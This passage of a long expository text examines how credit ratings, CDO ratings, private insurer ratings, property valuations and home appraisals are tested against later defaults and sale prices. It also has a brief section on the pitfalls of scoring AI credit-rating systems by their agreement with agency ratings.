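A company may lose its rating because it repays its bonds, merges with another company or stops paying for the rating. Of the nonfinancial companies that S&P rated B, 25% had defaulted ten years later and 55% no longer had a rating. S&P tries to record defaults by companies it has stopped rating, and these make up 14.8% of the defaults in its database. The one-year default rate excludes these defaults if S&P stopped rating the company before the year began. If struggling companies are more likely to drop their ratings, or if S&P misses some later defaults, the published rates are too low. The selective-outcomes problem is much milder here than for rejected loan applicants, since S&P can often find out whether a company defaulted after losing its rating.

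The one-year test also misses companies that get their first rating and default within the same year. Range Parent, a US manufacturer, got its first rating on 12 January 2024 and filed for bankruptcy 35 days later. It is one of the 145 defaults of 2024, but it had no rating on 1 January to test.

Companies that default and keep operating also complicate the record, because S&P treats them as new companies with new ratings. The cinema chain AMC defaulted in January, May and July 2024, each time from a new initial rating of CCC+. Repeat defaulters accounted for half of all defaults in the first two months of 2026, according to S&P Global Ratings' *This Week In Credit* (2026), and for 31% in the first nine months.

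A recent default is an obvious warning of another one. When more of the defaults come from repeat defaulters with very low ratings, the Gini ratio can rise even if analysts have become no better at spotting healthy companies that are about to decline. A stricter test would report first-time defaults separately.

### What counts as a default

Distressed exchanges made up 59.3% of the defaults in 2024. In these, a struggling company persuades lenders to accept new terms worth less than it originally promised. It might offer them 70 cents of new debt for each dollar of old debt, or swap the debt for shares. Another 22.1% of the defaults were bankruptcies, and only 18.6% were missed payments.

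S&P Global Ratings counts an exchange as a default if the company is distressed and investors receive materially less than originally promised. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid default by getting its lenders to accept a loss before the payment date. But it also means that most of the outcomes used to grade the ratings involve some judgment. S&P initially put distressed exchanges at 54% of the 145 defaults in 2024, and its annual study later put them at 59.3% of the same total.

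Whether distressed exchanges count as defaults makes a large difference in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies. Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress* (2026) gives a default rate of 1.6% without them and 4.7% with them. It also cites Moody's data showing that distressed restructurings made up about 65% of all corporate defaults in 2025.

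Because the agency classifies the exchanges, its ratings could influence the results. Suppose a BBB-rated company and a CCC-rated company both offer lenders 90 cents on the dollar. An analyst may be more likely to call the CCC company distressed, partly because of its existing rating. The agency would then count only the CCC company's exchange as a default, as its ratings had predicted, which would raise the Gini ratio. An outside researcher could check for this by applying one fixed rule to every exchange without looking at the rating, such as counting any loss of more than 5% of the debt's value as a default.

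### The perfect record of AAA companies

From 1981 to 2024, no company rated AAA on 1 January defaulted in the same year. Because there are few AAA companies, this record is only limited evidence that their default risk is close to zero.

If each company has a probability p of defaulting, and the defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none among n companies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that gives:

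n × p ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true risk of default could still be as high as 1% after 300 cases without a default. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is no more than 0.01%, an agency would need about 30,000 independent company-years without a default.

S&P has far fewer AAA company-years. Its tables give the share of AAA companies in each sector that moved to each other grade, and the smallest shares must represent single companies. Among AAA insurers, 0.07% is one case in about 1,500. The same calculation for every sector gives a total of about 3,900 AAA company-years since 1981. With no defaults within a year, the rule of three means the yearly risk could be as high as 3/3,900, or 0.08%. Companies rated A defaulted at an average rate of 0.05%, so the one-year record alone can't show that AAA companies are safer than A-rated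 ones.

Even 3,900 overstates the evidence, because it counts the same companies year after year and a single crisis affects them all. The record also doesn't cover the AAA ratings that agencies gave to pooled debt before the 2008 crisis.

Over longer periods, some AAA companies defaulted. Among insurers, the ten-year default rate was 1.54% for AAA, 1.53% for AA and 1.44% for A, so the rates were nearly equal and slightly higher for the better grades. The AAA rate is based on about 23 observations of default. Because S&P counts an insurer again every January, these could come from as few as three failed companies, which is too few to show whether the top grades rank insurers correctly. The evidence for the ranking is much stronger lower down the scale, where defaults are common.

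### Which agency is more accurate?

Other agencies publish similar studies. KBRA, a smaller US-based agency, found that from 2011 to 2025, companies it rated lower generally defaulted more often. These results don't show whether KBRA or S&P predicts defaults better, because the studies cover different companies and different years.

Krämer and Güttler (2008) made a fairer comparison in *On Comparing the Accuracy of Default Predictions in the Rating Industry*. They took 1,927 borrowers in 54 countries that had ratings from both Moody's and S&P at the end of 1998, and recorded which ones defaulted by the end of 2002. They converted the letter ratings into default probabilities and compared the agencies by several general standards. Under each standard, one agency ranked above the other only if it did at least as well across a whole family of comparisons. Neither agency ranked above the other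 under any of the standards.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two agencies rate the same 1,000 companies, of which 20 default:

| Group | Companies | Defaults, agency A | Defaults, agency B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 50 | 12 | 9 |
| Middle | 200 | 3 | 10 |
| Safest | 750 | 5 | 1 |

A lender that refuses only the riskiest group should prefer agency A, since it would suffer 8 defaults instead of 11. A pension fund that buys only from the safest group should prefer agency B, since it would suffer 1 default instead of 5. Agency B has the higher Gini ratio, 0.78 to 0.63, but the lender would still have fewer defaults using agency A. The two agencies' curves cross on the graph that S&P uses.

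Picking a single winner therefore requires deciding which mistakes matter most. This also applies when developers claim that their AI system beats a rating agency, since they could try several scores and report the one on which it wins. Choosing the score before the test, based on what the ratings are for, prevents this.

### Split ratings

Agencies often give the same borrower different credit ratings, even though Berg and colleagues put the correlation between their ratings at 0.99. As with the auditors who rated internal controls, a correlation doesn't show whether one agency is always a notch stricter than another.

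Morgan (2002), in *Rating Banks*, used split ratings to study which companies are hardest to judge. Moody's and S&P disagreed more often about new bonds from banks and insurers than about those from other companies. The splits were also more lopsided, with the same agency tending to give the lower grade. Among banks, disagreement was linked to loans and trading assets, whose risks outsiders can't easily see and managers can quickly change.

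The default record partly fits this explanation. Over one year, S&P ranks financial and nonfinancial companies about equally well. Over seven years, its Gini ratio for financial companies is 6 points lower. But S&P has recorded only 339 financial defaults since 1981, compared with 3,217 among nonfinancial companies, so a single banking crisis can greatly affect the figures for financial companies.

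Banks also disagree with the agencies. In one comparison, 64% of banks' internal ratings of the companies they lend to differed from the agency's rating. Some of the disagreement may arise because banks and agencies are measuring different risks. A bank may estimate the risk of default over the next year, whereas agencies try to look further ahead and avoid changing a rating with every turn in the economy. If a profitable company has a large debt due in five years, the bank might reasonably give it a better grade than the agency does. The bank may also have private information, such as how often the company has used its overdraft.

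When a bank and a rating agency disagree about a company's risk, later defaults can show which was right. A researcher could take the companies that the bank rated as riskier than the agency did, and compare them with companies that had the same agency rating but no such disagreement. If the first group defaults more often, the bank knew something that the agency's rating left out.

### AI systems that assign ratings

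AI researchers have built systems that produce a letter grade from a company's accounts and reports. *CreditARF* (2025) combines financial figures with features that FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, extracts from annual reports. The paper reports that adding the text made rating predictions 8% to 12% more accurate. *CreditXAI* (2025) divides the work among several AI agents that examine a company's business, finances and governance. It reports accuracy more than 7% higher than the best single agent's.

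Both papers treat an agency's rating as the correct answer, so "accuracy" measures agreement with an expert, the agency. Neither result shows how well the system predicts default.

A system can agree less with the agency and still predict defaults better. In the ten-company example, a system that copied the agency's list would agree with it completely and have the same Gini ratio, 0.75. Suppose another system moved the company in place 4, which later defaulted, up to place 2 and pushed the two survivors down one place each. It would agree with the agency on only 7 of the 10 places, but its Gini ratio would be a perfect 1.

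S&P rated the Swedish property company Samhällsbyggnadsbolaget BBB−, the lowest investment grade, a year before it defaulted in March 2024. An AI system graded on agreement with S&P would have lost a mark for rating the company CCC at the time and gained one for copying the BBB−. Training on agency ratings creates the same problem, because the system learns to reproduce the agency's mistakes along with its insights.

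High agreement may also be easy to achieve, because ratings change slowly. S&P left 77% of them unchanged between the start and end of 2024 and withdrew another 6%. A program that repeated January's rating would have been right in December for about 82% of the companies whose ratings S&P had not withdrawn. If a test includes companies that the system has already seen with an earlier rating, the system's accuracy should be compared with that program's. A better test would use companies absent from the training data and report separately how well the system predicts changes.

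Agreement with agency ratings is a reasonable goal for some purposes. Most companies have no agency rating, and a lender might want a cheap estimate of the grade S&P would give. But companies that pay for ratings tend to be larger and to borrow in bond markets, so a system that agrees with S&P on these companies may do worse on a family firm with a single bank loan.

Researchers would have to score an AI system against later defaults to find out whether it can assess credit risk. They should give it only information available on the rating date and compare its score with that of the agency's ratings of the same companies on that date. Old cases are risky for testing language models because the training data may include the outcome, such as 2024 news reports that AMC defaulted. Predictions about the coming year avoid this problem but take a year to check.

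Such a test also needs many companies. At the 2024 default rate of 1.9%, a random sample of 500 companies would include about ten defaults. If the true Gini ratio were around 0.86, the measured ratio could easily be off by 0.2. Even with all 6,815 companies that S&P rated at the start of 2024, the margin of error would be about 0.06. Researchers could therefore detect a difference only if an AI system were considerably better than the agency, or if they followed both for several years. Comparing the two on the same companies narrows the margin somewhat, because many of the same surprises raise or lower both ratios.

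## AAA ratings of pooled debt before the 2008 crisis

AAA-rated pooled debt did not match the nearly perfect record of AAA-rated companies. In the decade before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to well over a trillion dollars of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), then downgraded most of them within a few years. Researchers later obtained the inputs and outputs of the agencies' models for hundreds of these deals, so they could examine how the agencies reached their ratings as well as how the ratings turned out.

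### How a CDO produces AAA debt

A CDO buys a pool of debts, such as corporate loans or mortgage-backed bonds, and pays for it by selling slices of its own debt, called tranches. Money from the pool goes to the top slice first and to the bottom slice last, so the bottom slice takes the first losses. A pool of mediocre loans can support a very safe top slice if the slices below it are thick enough to absorb the losses.

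The safe size of the top slice depends on how likely the debts are to default together. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans of 1 million each, every loan has a 10% chance of default, and lenders recover nothing from a default. Suppose also that an AAA slice may have at most a 0.1% chance of loss. If the loans default independently, the chance of more than 20 defaults is about 0.08%, so the AAA slice can be 80 million.

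Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a recession, and each loan has a 30% chance of default in a recession and a 5% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still 10%, but the AAA slice can be only 58 million, because reducing its chance of loss to 0.08% takes 42 million of protection. If an agency assumed that the loans default independently and rated 80 million AAA, investors in that slice would face about a 20% chance of loss.

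### The model's answer and the agency's

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. Their paper does not name the agency, but their later work identifies the rating model as S&P's. For each pool, the model calculated a default rate high enough that the chance of exceeding it was within the agency's limit for AAA. If that rate was 30%, the model allowed an AAA slice of 70%. Griffin and Tang compared this figure with the slice the agency actually rated AAA.

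In the full draft from 2009, Griffin and Tang report that an average of 63.4% of the pool qualified for AAA under the model, while the agency rated 75.5% AAA. The agency's share was larger in 84% of the deals, and they call the difference the adjustment. To check whether the model was unusual, they ran a standard simulation with the agency's average inputs. Under the simulation 58% qualified, and its results correlated with the model's at 0.82. The model's results correlated with the AAA shares the agency granted at only 0.49.

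The agency made its largest adjustments to deals for which the model gave the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth of deals, the model's AAA share was 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency granted 85.3% with almost no adjustment. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since granting every deal about 75% would also produce it, but an agency that did so would have made little use of the model.

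An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager, insurance on the top slice or access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang found that these three factors explained less than 1% of the variation in adjustments beyond what their other variables explained. The agency's separate cash flow analysis didn't account for the adjustments either. An unmeasured factor might have, but if it had made the deals safer, those with larger adjustments should have held up at least as well as others. They suffered worse downgrades, even when compared with deals of the same type and year. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings were intact.

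Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the slices the agency rated AAA met only the default limit it published for AA. Using this looser limit added just 2.7 percentage points to the size of the average AAA slice. They estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits, the slices it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average.

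### Two agencies with the same answer

Most of these deals had ratings from more than one agency. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, collected data on 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. Of the slices that Moody's and S&P both rated and at least one of them rated AAA, both rated 96.3% AAA, measured by value.

For 716 of the deals, the researchers also had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the pooled debts were to default differed by an average of 30.3%, and their estimates of default correlation differed by 57.2%. Their methods also differed, with S&P simulating defaults across the whole pool and Moody's replacing the pool with a smaller number of independent debts. Under Moody's method, 100 related loans might count as 40 unrelated ones.

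To measure what the assumptions alone contributed, Griffin and colleagues put both sets through their copy of S&P's model. The resulting AAA slices differed by an average of 6 percentage points of the pool. Differences between the two agencies' models did not cancel this out. The agencies reached the same final size by adjusting their models' results, as in this invented deal:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
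|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of default | 12% | 16% |
| Assumed correlation | Low | High |
| AAA slice the model allows | 78% | 70% |
| Adjustment | +2 points | +10 points |
| AAA slice granted | 80% | 80% |

The agencies' results match in the last row, but the rows above it show that they disagreed about the risk and that B overrode its own model by a wide margin. Comparing only the last row would make the deal seem easy to judge. A study that grades experts by agreement therefore has to record their assumptions and adjustments as well as their final figures.

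The hidden disagreement also predicted later downgrades. Where S&P had originally considered a pool riskier than Moody's had, S&P later tended to downgrade the deal further than Moody's did. A one-standard-deviation increase in the initial disagreement was associated with 76% higher odds of a larger S&P downgrade, after controlling for both agencies' adjustments. The link was statistically significant in every version of the test except the one without controls for S&P's mass downgrades. Investors had not demanded higher yields on the deals where the agencies disagreed.

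The agencies did not reach their 96.3% agreement independently. Banks could run the agencies' software before asking for a rating, and CDO documents often made the sale conditional on particular ratings. A banker could also tell one agency what the other was thinking. Like the admissions readers who could see each other's scores, the agencies were likely to agree whatever the quality of their judgment.

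### Why the ratings were too high

One explanation for the inflated ratings is rating shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and uses the most favourable. This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies estimate the right size of the AAA slice with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the issuer uses only the larger estimate, the slice is 3.4 points too big on average. But if the issuer needs both agencies to approve, the smaller estimate sets the limit, and the slice is 3.4 points too small on average. About 85% of AAA debt by value had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, so shopping among honest agencies can't explain most of the inflation.

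Shopping also implies that deals with one rating should do worse, because some of them will have failed to get a second. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found this pattern in downgrades up to January 2008. Griffin and colleagues followed the deals until June 2010 and found the opposite. The odds of an "event of default", a breach of the terms in the prospectus, were about 0.37 times as high for deals with one rating as for deals with two. Events of default are better evidence than downgrades because they don't depend on the agencies' later opinions. But only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

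Rating catering is when an agency relaxes its standards to win business. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P added about 7 points to its own model's result. When S&P's model allowed more, Moody's added about 3.5 points. Both agencies' upward adjustments predicted later downgrades, which counts against the view that the adjustments reflected useful information. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official US inquiry into the crisis that he could refuse only one especially questionable deal, and that the banker then got two AAA ratings elsewhere.

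The statistical evidence has gaps. Moody's did not publish its model's results, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. S&P also tended to adjust the AAA slice downwards when Moody's model allowed a smaller one, which competitive pressure to be generous would not explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks often designed deals around Moody's model, so they sometimes asked S&P for a smaller AAA slice than it would have allowed. The researchers conclude that catering fits the results best but do not rule out other explanations.

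Catering cannot account for the whole collapse, though. Griffin and Tang's 2009 figures for different kinds of pool show why:

| Debts in the pool | Average adjustment | AAA slices downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Slices of other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63.0% |

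The mortgage deals had the smallest adjustments and the most downgrades. Within each type, larger adjustments went with worse results, but adjustments cannot be the main reason mortgages did worse than corporate loans. The most likely reason is that the model's inputs for mortgages were badly wrong. If so, an agency that followed its model exactly would still have granted AAA slices that were much too large.

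Whether that error was honest depends partly on whether anyone could have foreseen the fall in house prices. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. An unforeseen fall could explain why so many ratings failed at once, but not why the agency rated more debt AAA than its own model supported, or why the deals with the largest adjustments did worst. All the mortgage deals faced the same fall in prices, so comparing them with one another largely removes its effect.

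### How much evidence an AAA rating needs

Pollanen (2026), in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, argues that even a perfectly honest agency probably lacked the information to justify these ratings. Suppose an agency examines 20,000 slices, half of which will fail, and wants its AAA label to be right 99.99% of the time. If it approves nearly all the 10,000 good slices, it can approve only one of the 10,000 bad ones. It must therefore be about 10,000 times as likely to approve a good slice as a bad one. The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem:

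required ratio = reliability / (1 − reliability) × share that fail / share that survive

At 99.9% reliability, which Pollanen takes as roughly the historical record of AAA companies over five years, the required ratio is still 999.

Pollanen assumes that the agencies could give AAA ratings to sound slices at no more than 100 times the rate for slices due to fail. Published models of loan defaults rank the good loan above the bad one in up to about 90% of pairs, a Gini coefficient of 0.8. If the scores of good and bad loans follow normal curves with equal spread, a model this accurate that approves one bad loan in 1,000 will approve about one good loan in ten, a ratio of about 100. At that ratio, if half the slices were due to fail, the AAA label would be right 100 times out of 101, or about 99% of the time.

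The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Pollanen bases the 50% failure rate on the crash, when more than 80% of AAA slices of mortgage CDOs from the worst years fell to junk. If 99% of the slices would have survived, the required ratio at 99.99% reliability falls to 101, almost exactly the assumed limit. For companies, Pollanen uses 99% and a limit of about 300, and finds that AAA ratings are achievable. This is a weak test of the theory, because the chosen inputs largely determine the result.

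Pollanen counts any downgrade to junk within five years as a failure, whereas the 99.9% benchmark comes from corporate defaults. A CDO slice can fall to junk and still repay in full, so CDOs face a stricter test than AAA companies did.

The limit of 100 is also an assumption taken from models that predict loan defaults. Pollanen acknowledges that an issuer can make a slice safer without new information by putting more protection beneath it. In the earlier example, this shrank the AAA slice from 80 million to 58 million. The argument therefore applies to the slices that banks actually sold and does not show that pooled debt can never deserve an AAA rating.

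The argument is weakest when applied to today's collateralized loan obligations, which pool corporate loans. Pollanen assumes, without deriving the figure, that only 40% of candidate slices would survive, although no AAA slice of a collateralized loan obligation has ever lost principal. That record still calls for caution, because the loans behind AAA slices were worth less than the slices in early 2009, and in June 2020, 12.5% of the deals that reported results had AAA slices that failed S&P's own model test.

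A simpler calculation supports Pollanen's main point about mortgages. Suppose a nationwide fall in house prices would ruin 80% of AAA slices. For the AAA rating to be 99.9% reliable over five years, the chance of such a fall in that time would have to be below 0.001/0.8, or 1 in 800. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 2,400 independent five-year periods without such a fall. Sharma's defence that the agencies could not foresee the fall therefore undermines their ratings, because it implies they had no basis for treating it as that unlikely.

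### Private ratings held by insurers

Insurers now hold large amounts of debt with private letter ratings, which an agency shares only with the issuer and certain investors. Life insurers' holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to about 12% of their bond portfolios, according to a May 2026 working paper by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. A higher rating lets an insurer hold less capital against the same bond, so insurers, like issuers, have a reason to prefer a generous agency.

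The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, has its own office for grading investments. In a 2024 report, NAIC staff examined 109 securities that had moved from the office's grade to a private rating in 2023. About 97% received a better grade, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The average improvement was 2.74 notches, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. Smaller agencies rated securities 3.01 notches higher than the office did, and larger agencies 1.9 notches higher, as The DESK's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle* reports. The change moved 17 securities from junk to investment grade.

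In May 2025, NAIC (2025) withdrew the report for editorial work to clarify the analysis, saying that others could misconstrue or misuse its information. In its statement, NAIC did not identify an error in the figures. Fitch, a large agency, had cited the figures to criticize its smaller competitors. KBRA, one of those competitors, objected that the 109 securities were among 8,152 with private ratings.

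The main problem with the comparison is that insurers had reason to switch when they expected a better grade, so the securities that moved probably show a bigger gap than a random sample would. A larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias. The comparison also can't show whether the NAIC office was too strict or the agencies too lenient.

Li, Oh and Ricciardi used later outcomes instead. They found that insurers wrote down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated bonds with the same NAIC grade, but agencies downgraded the private ones less often. From the difference in write-downs, the researchers inferred that private ratings were roughly two to three notches too high. Correcting for this would require life insurers to hold up to $4.5 billion more capital, according to Institutional Investor.

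KBRA disputes the inference. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for the agency, point out that a write-down is an accounting decision rather than a default, and that the study counts a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million. The strongest results come from junk-rated bonds, which make up only about 10% of private ratings, but the capital estimate lowers every private rating by two notches. They calculate that $4 billion is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. The data do not identify which agency rated each bond, so readers cannot tell from the study whether KBRA's own ratings were inflated.

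These are fair caveats about the size of the estimate, especially for investment-grade bonds, but they do not explain why write-downs were more common at the same grade. Cox and colleagues would prefer studies of defaults and rating changes, but rating changes would be a poor test because an agency that was slow to admit bad news would make few downgrades and look accurate. Write-downs at least come from the insurer rather than the agency, though the insurer has its own reasons to delay them.

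The NAIC has since taken more power to question ratings. Since 2022 it has required reports that explain the reasoning behind private ratings, which give its staff some of the information about inputs that CDO investors lacked. By summer 2026 it could also challenge an agency's rating. The NAIC describes a procedure in which its office makes its own assessment and can ask to set the rating aside if the two differ by at least three notches. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the NAIC proposed further checks on ratings and valuations in September 2026.

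The three-notch threshold allows for honest disagreement, much like the range an auditor accepts around an estimate. It would catch a single rating that was far too high, but an agency that rated every bond two notches too high would pass each time, and its ratings would understate the risk of the whole portfolio. To detect that, the NAIC would have to average the differences across all of an agency's ratings, including differences too small to challenge.

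## Property valuations tested against sale prices

Most owners of buildings eventually sell, and each sale gives a price to compare with the last valuation. An insurer, by contrast, may hold a privately rated bond to maturity and never learn what a buyer would have paid for it. Property researchers use "valuation accuracy" to mean the difference between a valuation and the sale price, which grades valuers by later outcome. They also study "valuation variation", the difference between valuers' figures for the same property, which grades them by expert agreement.

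### Commercial buildings

Investment funds have their buildings valued regularly, and MSCI, a company that compiles property indexes from those valuations, checks them against sale prices every year. Kakka and Vargas (2026), in *Valuation and Sale Price Comparison Analysis*, cover 2,018 sales in 26 countries during 2025, worth $61.2 billion. They ignore any valuation from the three months before a sale, because the valuer might have known that a sale was coming. They take the last valuation before that, move it up or down with the local market, add any money the owner has since spent on the building, and calculate:

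difference = (sale price − adjusted valuation) / adjusted valuation

Suppose one building has an adjusted valuation of 10 million and sells for 12 million, and another has an adjusted valuation of 40 million and sells for 38 million. The average difference weighted by value, which measures bias, is zero because the two differences of 2 million cancel out. The average absolute difference, which ignores direction and measures the typical size of an error, is 4 million out of 50 million, or 8%.

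| Sales | Average difference | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, 2025 | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| All countries, ten-year average | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| UK, 2025 | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| US, 2025 | −1.9% | 6.8% |
| US, 2023 | −9.0% | 11.7% |

A positive difference means buildings sold for more than their valuations. The average difference for 2025 was close to zero partly because the market was calm. MSCI's *Lighter Transaction Evidence May Not Be the Constraint for Valuations* (2026) reports that prices were 2.9% above valuations on average from 2000 to 2025, but 2.6% below them in the downturns of 2008, 2009, 2023 and 2024. Valuers rely on completed sales, so their figures tend to lag behind the market both when prices rise and when they fall.

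The adjustment for market movements doesn't remove this lag, because MSCI measures those movements with its own index, which is based on valuations. If prices fall by 10% and valuers have so far recognised only 4%, a building that was valued perfectly last year will seem to have been overvalued. The differences therefore reflect both individual valuers' mistakes and the whole profession's slow reaction.

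MSCI concludes that fast-moving markets reduce valuation accuracy more than a shortage of sales does. The absolute difference between valuations and sale prices had a correlation of 0.46 with the speed of the market and 0.26 with the number of sales. With at most 26 yearly observations, the gap between those two correlations could easily be due to chance.

The sample probably also makes valuations look more accurate than they are. Kakka and Vargas leave out sales that differ from the valuation by 50% or more, which may remove data errors but also removes the largest valuation errors. The sales they include made up 3.1% of the index by value. Owners can keep a building rather than sell it far below its valuation, so the sample may miss some of the overvaluation in a slump.

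### Twenty valuers and one office building

Valuers agree with one another fairly well when they work from the same information. Lundström and Gustafsson (2006), in *Valuation variation*, gave Stockholm valuers details of a real city-centre office building and its leases, and asked each to value the building alone by discounted cash flow (DCF). They ran almost the same experiment in three different years.

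| Year | Valuers | Within 10% of the average | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 11 | 12% |
| 2001 | 18 | 18 | 6% |
| 2005 | 16 | 15 | 6% |

If the values followed a normal curve, two valuers picked at random would typically have differed by about 11% in 2000 and 6% in the later years. The median difference between the insurance underwriters in the noise audit was 55%.

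When the valuers did the first experiment, rents in central Stockholm had been rising fast and were about to start falling. Differences in their forecasts of the rent the building could earn once its short leases ended explained 75% of the variation in their valuations. They disagreed much less about the discount rate than about the rent. Some valuers took part in more than one experiment, which may also have brought the later valuations closer together.

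Lundström and Gustafsson point out that widely shared methods and parameter values create a consensus about market value. That consensus can influence what buyers pay, so a later sale price may match a valuation partly because the buyer relied on a valuation too.

### The permitted bracket in English courts

A client who loses money because of a bad valuation can sue the valuer for negligence. In English courts, the judge compares the valuation with the figure a competent valuer would have reached from the information available at the time, not with a later sale price. The judge sets a bracket around that figure, and the claim normally fails if the valuation falls inside it.

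The usual margins of error come from K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis, a 2010 case about four hotels in England. The judge put the margin as low as 5% either side for a standard home, usually 10% for a one-off property, and 15% or more for a property with exceptional features. The valuer had made errors of method, according to Estates Gazette's *K/S Lincoln and others v CB Richard Ellis Hotels Ltd*. The judge still dismissed the claim because the valuation was within 10%, according to RICS's record of the case (2010). A year later, another judge chose 8% for a home worth £175,000, so any valuation from about £160,000 to £190,000 was acceptable, according to Maitland Chambers' *Paratus AMC Ltd & RMAC 2005 NS1 Plc v Countrywide Surveyors Ltd* (2011).

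The Court of Appeal's *Rowland Phillip Bratt v Nigel Lawson Jones* (2025) shows how much can depend on the width. Rowland Bratt owned land in Oxfordshire with permission for 82 homes, and a developer had the right to buy it for 90% of its market value, less certain sums. Bratt's surveyor valued the land at £8 million and the developer's surveyor at £1,766,000. Nigel Jones, the independent valuer they appointed to settle the matter, chose £4,075,000, and Bratt sued him.

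The trial judge put the correct value at £4,746,860, so Jones was too low by £671,860, or 14.15%.

| Margin | Lowest acceptable value | Jones's £4,075,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £4,272,174 | Outside |
| 15% | £4,034,831 | Inside, by £40,169 |

The judge held that a margin of "anywhere between 10% and 15%" was appropriate and dismissed the claim. He added that if the valuation had fallen outside that margin, he would have been inclined to find that Jones had handled one set of building costs without due care, and to award Bratt £495,000.

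Jones therefore escaped liability for an apparent mistake because the rest of his valuation was close enough to the judge's. A valuer who made the same £550,000 mistake, but whose other judgments came out 5% below the judge's, would have valued the property at about £3.96 million, which is outside the bracket. Critics have long objected that this rewards luck, since care depends on how the valuer did the work and a careless valuer can still produce an acceptable figure.

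The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in May 2025 but took the objection seriously. It cited an older judgment in which Lord Hoffmann imagined a forecaster who carelessly counts some sales twice when predicting profits. The mistake is smaller than the forecast's normal margin of error, but it makes the whole range of likely results too high, and the buyer never agreed to bear that risk. The judges said they were bound by precedent and that only the Supreme Court could settle the question. For now, a client has to prove both that the figure was outside the bracket and that the valuer was careless.

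The width of the bracket is also open to doubt. It began as the opinion of valuers who gave evidence in court, and *Property valuation variation and the 'margin of error' in the UK* (Crosby, Lavers and Murdoch, 1998) found no empirical basis for it. Expert witnesses often disagreed with each other by more than the gap they said suggested negligence. *Valuation Accuracy and Variation* (Skitmore, Irons and Armitage) reviews earlier research and cites findings that about one valuation in ten misses by more than 20%.

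In MSCI's figures for 2025, the average absolute difference between valuation and sale price was 8.6%, without weighting by value. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about a third of the valuations were more than 10% from the price. A sale price also depends on who happened to bid, so a difference of that size doesn't by itself show that the valuer was negligent.

### Home appraisers who know the price

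When an American buys a home with a mortgage, the lender usually orders an appraisal after the buyer and seller have agreed on a price, and the appraiser sees the contract. The *PAVE Update on Property Valuation Inequalities* covers 27.7 million of these appraisals from 2013 to 2023. It was published by the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many US mortgages from lenders. Only 9.2% of the appraisals were below the agreed price, while 25.9% matched it exactly and 64.8% were above it.

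A low appraisal can force the buyer to find more cash or cause the sale to fall through, so appraisers have a reason to avoid one. But appraisals at or above the contract price could also mean that buyers were getting good deals. To separate these explanations, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues studied 8,533 foreclosed homes in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (2016). Two appraisers had valued each home within six months, with no alterations in between. Fannie Mae hired the first appraiser before listing the home, and the buyer's lender hired the second, who knew the contract price.

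| | Appraiser who did not know the price | Appraiser who knew the price |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the contract price | −1.0% | +4.0% |
| Exactly equal to the contract price | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Within 10% of the contract price | 60.6% | 84.3% |

After allowing for changes in local house prices, the second appraisal was 4.2% higher on average. It was at or above the contract price for 92.7% of the homes.

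The last row of the table shows why the sale price is not an independent check. The second group would seem far more accurate if appraisers were graded by their distance from the price, but only because its members had already seen that price. The price can also move towards the appraisal. Eriksen and colleagues note that when an appraisal comes in low, buyer and seller often cut the price to match it, and the records then show an appraisal with no error.

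Appraisers value a home by taking recent sales of similar homes, adjusting each price for differences such as an extra bathroom, and combining the results. If three adjusted prices are $190,000, $200,000 and $210,000, the plain average is $200,000, but an appraiser can match a contract price of $205,000 by weighting them 10%, 30% and 60%. Appraisers who knew the contract price nearly always put more weight on the expensive sales when the plain average fell below it, but rarely did when the average was already high enough. Among appraisers who didn't know the price, the weighting did not change sharply at that point.

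A contract price is evidence of what a home is worth, so an appraiser could reasonably adjust a valuation towards it. But an appraiser who used the price only as evidence would adjust down as readily as up. In a separate study using a new measure of bias, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019, *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*) found more bias when appraisers dealt with loan officers and estate agents they often worked with. This looks more like the effect of commercial pressure than of learning from the contract price.

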